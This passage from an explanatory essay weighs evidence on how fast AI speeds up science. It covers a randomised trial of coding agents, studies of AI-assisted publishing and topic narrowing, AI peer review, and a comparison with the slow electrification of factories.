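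After six months, the researchers with free access had started 14 per cent more projects than the control group. They had submitted or posted 3.5 per cent more papers, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to +14.5 per cent, so this difference could easily be due to chance. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good.

Six months is a short time in social science, and many of the extra projects may yet become papers. The control group also used AI; 35 per cent of them used it for data analysis, for example, compared with 42 per cent of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering people a better tool, which is smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. Even so, the trial makes it very unlikely that handing out coding agents doubles a field's output within half a year.

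Anthropic also followed 248 researchers who had taken up coding agents on their own. These researchers posted 27 per cent more papers than people who hadn't, and the grader gave their work higher scores. But people who try new tools early may have been more productive to begin with, and the much smaller gain in the randomised groups suggests that this explains a good part of the difference.

### More papers, narrower fields

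That warning applies to the largest study of AI and published science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify which of about 41 million natural science papers had relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

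This doesn't show that AI makes scientists three times as fast, because a scientist with a big grant, a large dataset and several capable students is more likely to use AI and would publish a lot without it. The papers also go back to decades before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model for a special purpose, which few people could do.

Hao and colleagues also found that, although each user of AI seemed to gain, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and the scientists who followed it up engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so its users crowd into the same well-studied areas.

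In Codreanu's survey, more than 60 per cent of scientists said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, yet nearly half said it encouraged safer projects. Both can be true, since a chemist may borrow a method from physics for the first time and then apply it to a problem that hundreds of other chemists are also working on because the data are easy to get.

A 5 per cent narrowing of topics would be a small loss compared with much faster progress on those that remain, but the loss would be greater if the missing topics included one that would have become as important as group theory. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* blames the pull towards safe work more on universities than on AI, because universities judge researchers by numbers of papers, grants and citations. On that view, AI makes an existing problem worse by helping people produce more of what universities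 count.

### Who reads all these papers?

Experts usually review papers without pay before a journal or conference publishes them, and this system is under strain. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and that its committee of reviewers tripled to 28,000 people. A field can't keep tripling its reviewers, and reviewing takes time away from their own research.

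AI could take over some of the work of reviewing papers. The AAAI conference added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors considered unusually good. They found that the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct.

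AI can also do checks that people almost never have time for. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles, using their published data and code. A reviewer who reran one article a day would need more than 12 years to do the same. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though some of these discrepancies may be trivial.

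AI reviewers have weaknesses too. Journalist Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, describes how easily authors could mislead them. Torres (2026), in *No. 030*, reports that the system behind Google's Deep Review, a tool for checking manuscripts, found 26 of 29 known errors in a small test, but some users found that it also objected to correct proofs. No reviewer, human or AI, can tell from a manuscript whether someone mislabelled the test tubes. AI may therefore relieve the strain in economics and mathematics well before it does in fields where checking a result means repeating an experiment.

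### Why useful inventions spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays like these to determine how quickly AI changes the world. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the change will be about as gradual as it was with electricity or the internet. By "normal" they mean that the technology has to pass through several stages, each of which limits how fast it can advance. They think a normal technology can still be important, since electricity changed nearly everything.

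Invention, which includes new methods and more capable models, is the fastest stage in the spread of AI. Next, developers have to turn a model into an application that works reliably in a particular job. Then people have to adopt it, which involves learning when to trust it and changing their routines. Finally, organisations have to change their structures, and governments their rules. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. One example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases.

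*Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) points out that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the rate of discovery rose far less. If producing papers was never the bottleneck, a tool that helps people produce more of them may only increase the number waiting for review.

The best-known historical case for their view is the slow electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not reach half until around 1920.

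The delay had good reasons. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, new expertise and owners willing to abandon steam equipment that still worked. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

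A laboratory that uses AI to write papers faster but changes nothing else may miss much of the benefit. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies, people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

### Can AI help with its own adoption?

When electric motors were introduced, people had to redesign the factory, train the workers and explain the motors to the owner. AI can do a version of all these things itself. It can write the software that connects it to an old instrument, convert twenty years of badly labelled data into a usable form, and teach a researcher a new method in the middle of a project. It also needs no new wiring in the laboratory. If adoption is mostly intellectual work, better AI should speed it up, and the speed of each of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would no longer be limited separately.

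Software companies took up AI agents early, so they are a good place to study how new methods spread. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and found that those who adopted the agents completed about 24 per cent more code changes than they otherwise would have. But these engineers first tried the agents mainly because people they knew were using them.

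Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that not all of the gain in coding reached the finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more changes back. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Firms could have AI do the reviewing too, but even with good AI, managers would need time to decide how far to trust code that no person has read and who takes the blame when it fails.

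AI might also spread through new laboratories, even if existing ones don't change. The industries that electrified first were largely the fast-growing ones, which were building new factories anyway. Similarly, a new institute could design its work around AI and robots from the start. If it made discoveries much faster than its rivals, funders would notice. It would still depend on the same suppliers and regulators as its rivals, so its advantage would be greatest in fields that rely little on either.

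### How fast scientists took up AI

Scientists have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a worldwide survey of researchers' use of AI tools. Anthropic surveyed social scientists about their use of coding agents, and Torres reports on a study of 226,000 American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering.

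| What people adopted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools, among researchers worldwide | 37% in 2024 | 58% in 2025 |
| Coding agents, among quantitative social scientists | 20% in March 2026 | 40% in October 2026 |
| AI-generated writing, in US science and engineering dissertations | near zero before 2023 | 29% in 2026 |
| Electric motors, as a share of US factory power | under 5% in 1899 | about 50% around 1920 |

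The comparison isn't exact, because a scientist counts as a user after asking a chatbot a few questions, whereas a factory owner had to pay for motors. But a doubling in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are slow to try AI. Competition helps explain the doubling, since almost 60 per cent of the scientists in *Nature*'s poll thought they would fall behind without AI.

The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more strongly on what happens after people start using AI. Only 27 per cent of researchers in the worldwide survey thought they had enough training. Torres describes a separate survey of 4,003 American researchers, which found that researchers adopted the tools faster than universities provided guidance.

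Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers mostly used Claude to analyse data and write. They used it much less for coming up with ideas and gathering data, which they considered the most important parts of research. They hardly used it for the tasks AI is worst at, most of which are physical.

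The same study uses an economic model to estimate how much faster research could go. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with AI's present abilities and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts, but they suggest that a tenfold speed-up in these two fields is possible only if AI does nearly all of the thinking, including choosing the questions. The doubling is far above the 3.5 per cent found in the trial with social scientists. That trial covered different fields and was too short for many projects to finish, but some of the gap probably arises because scientists have started using AI without reorganising their work around it.
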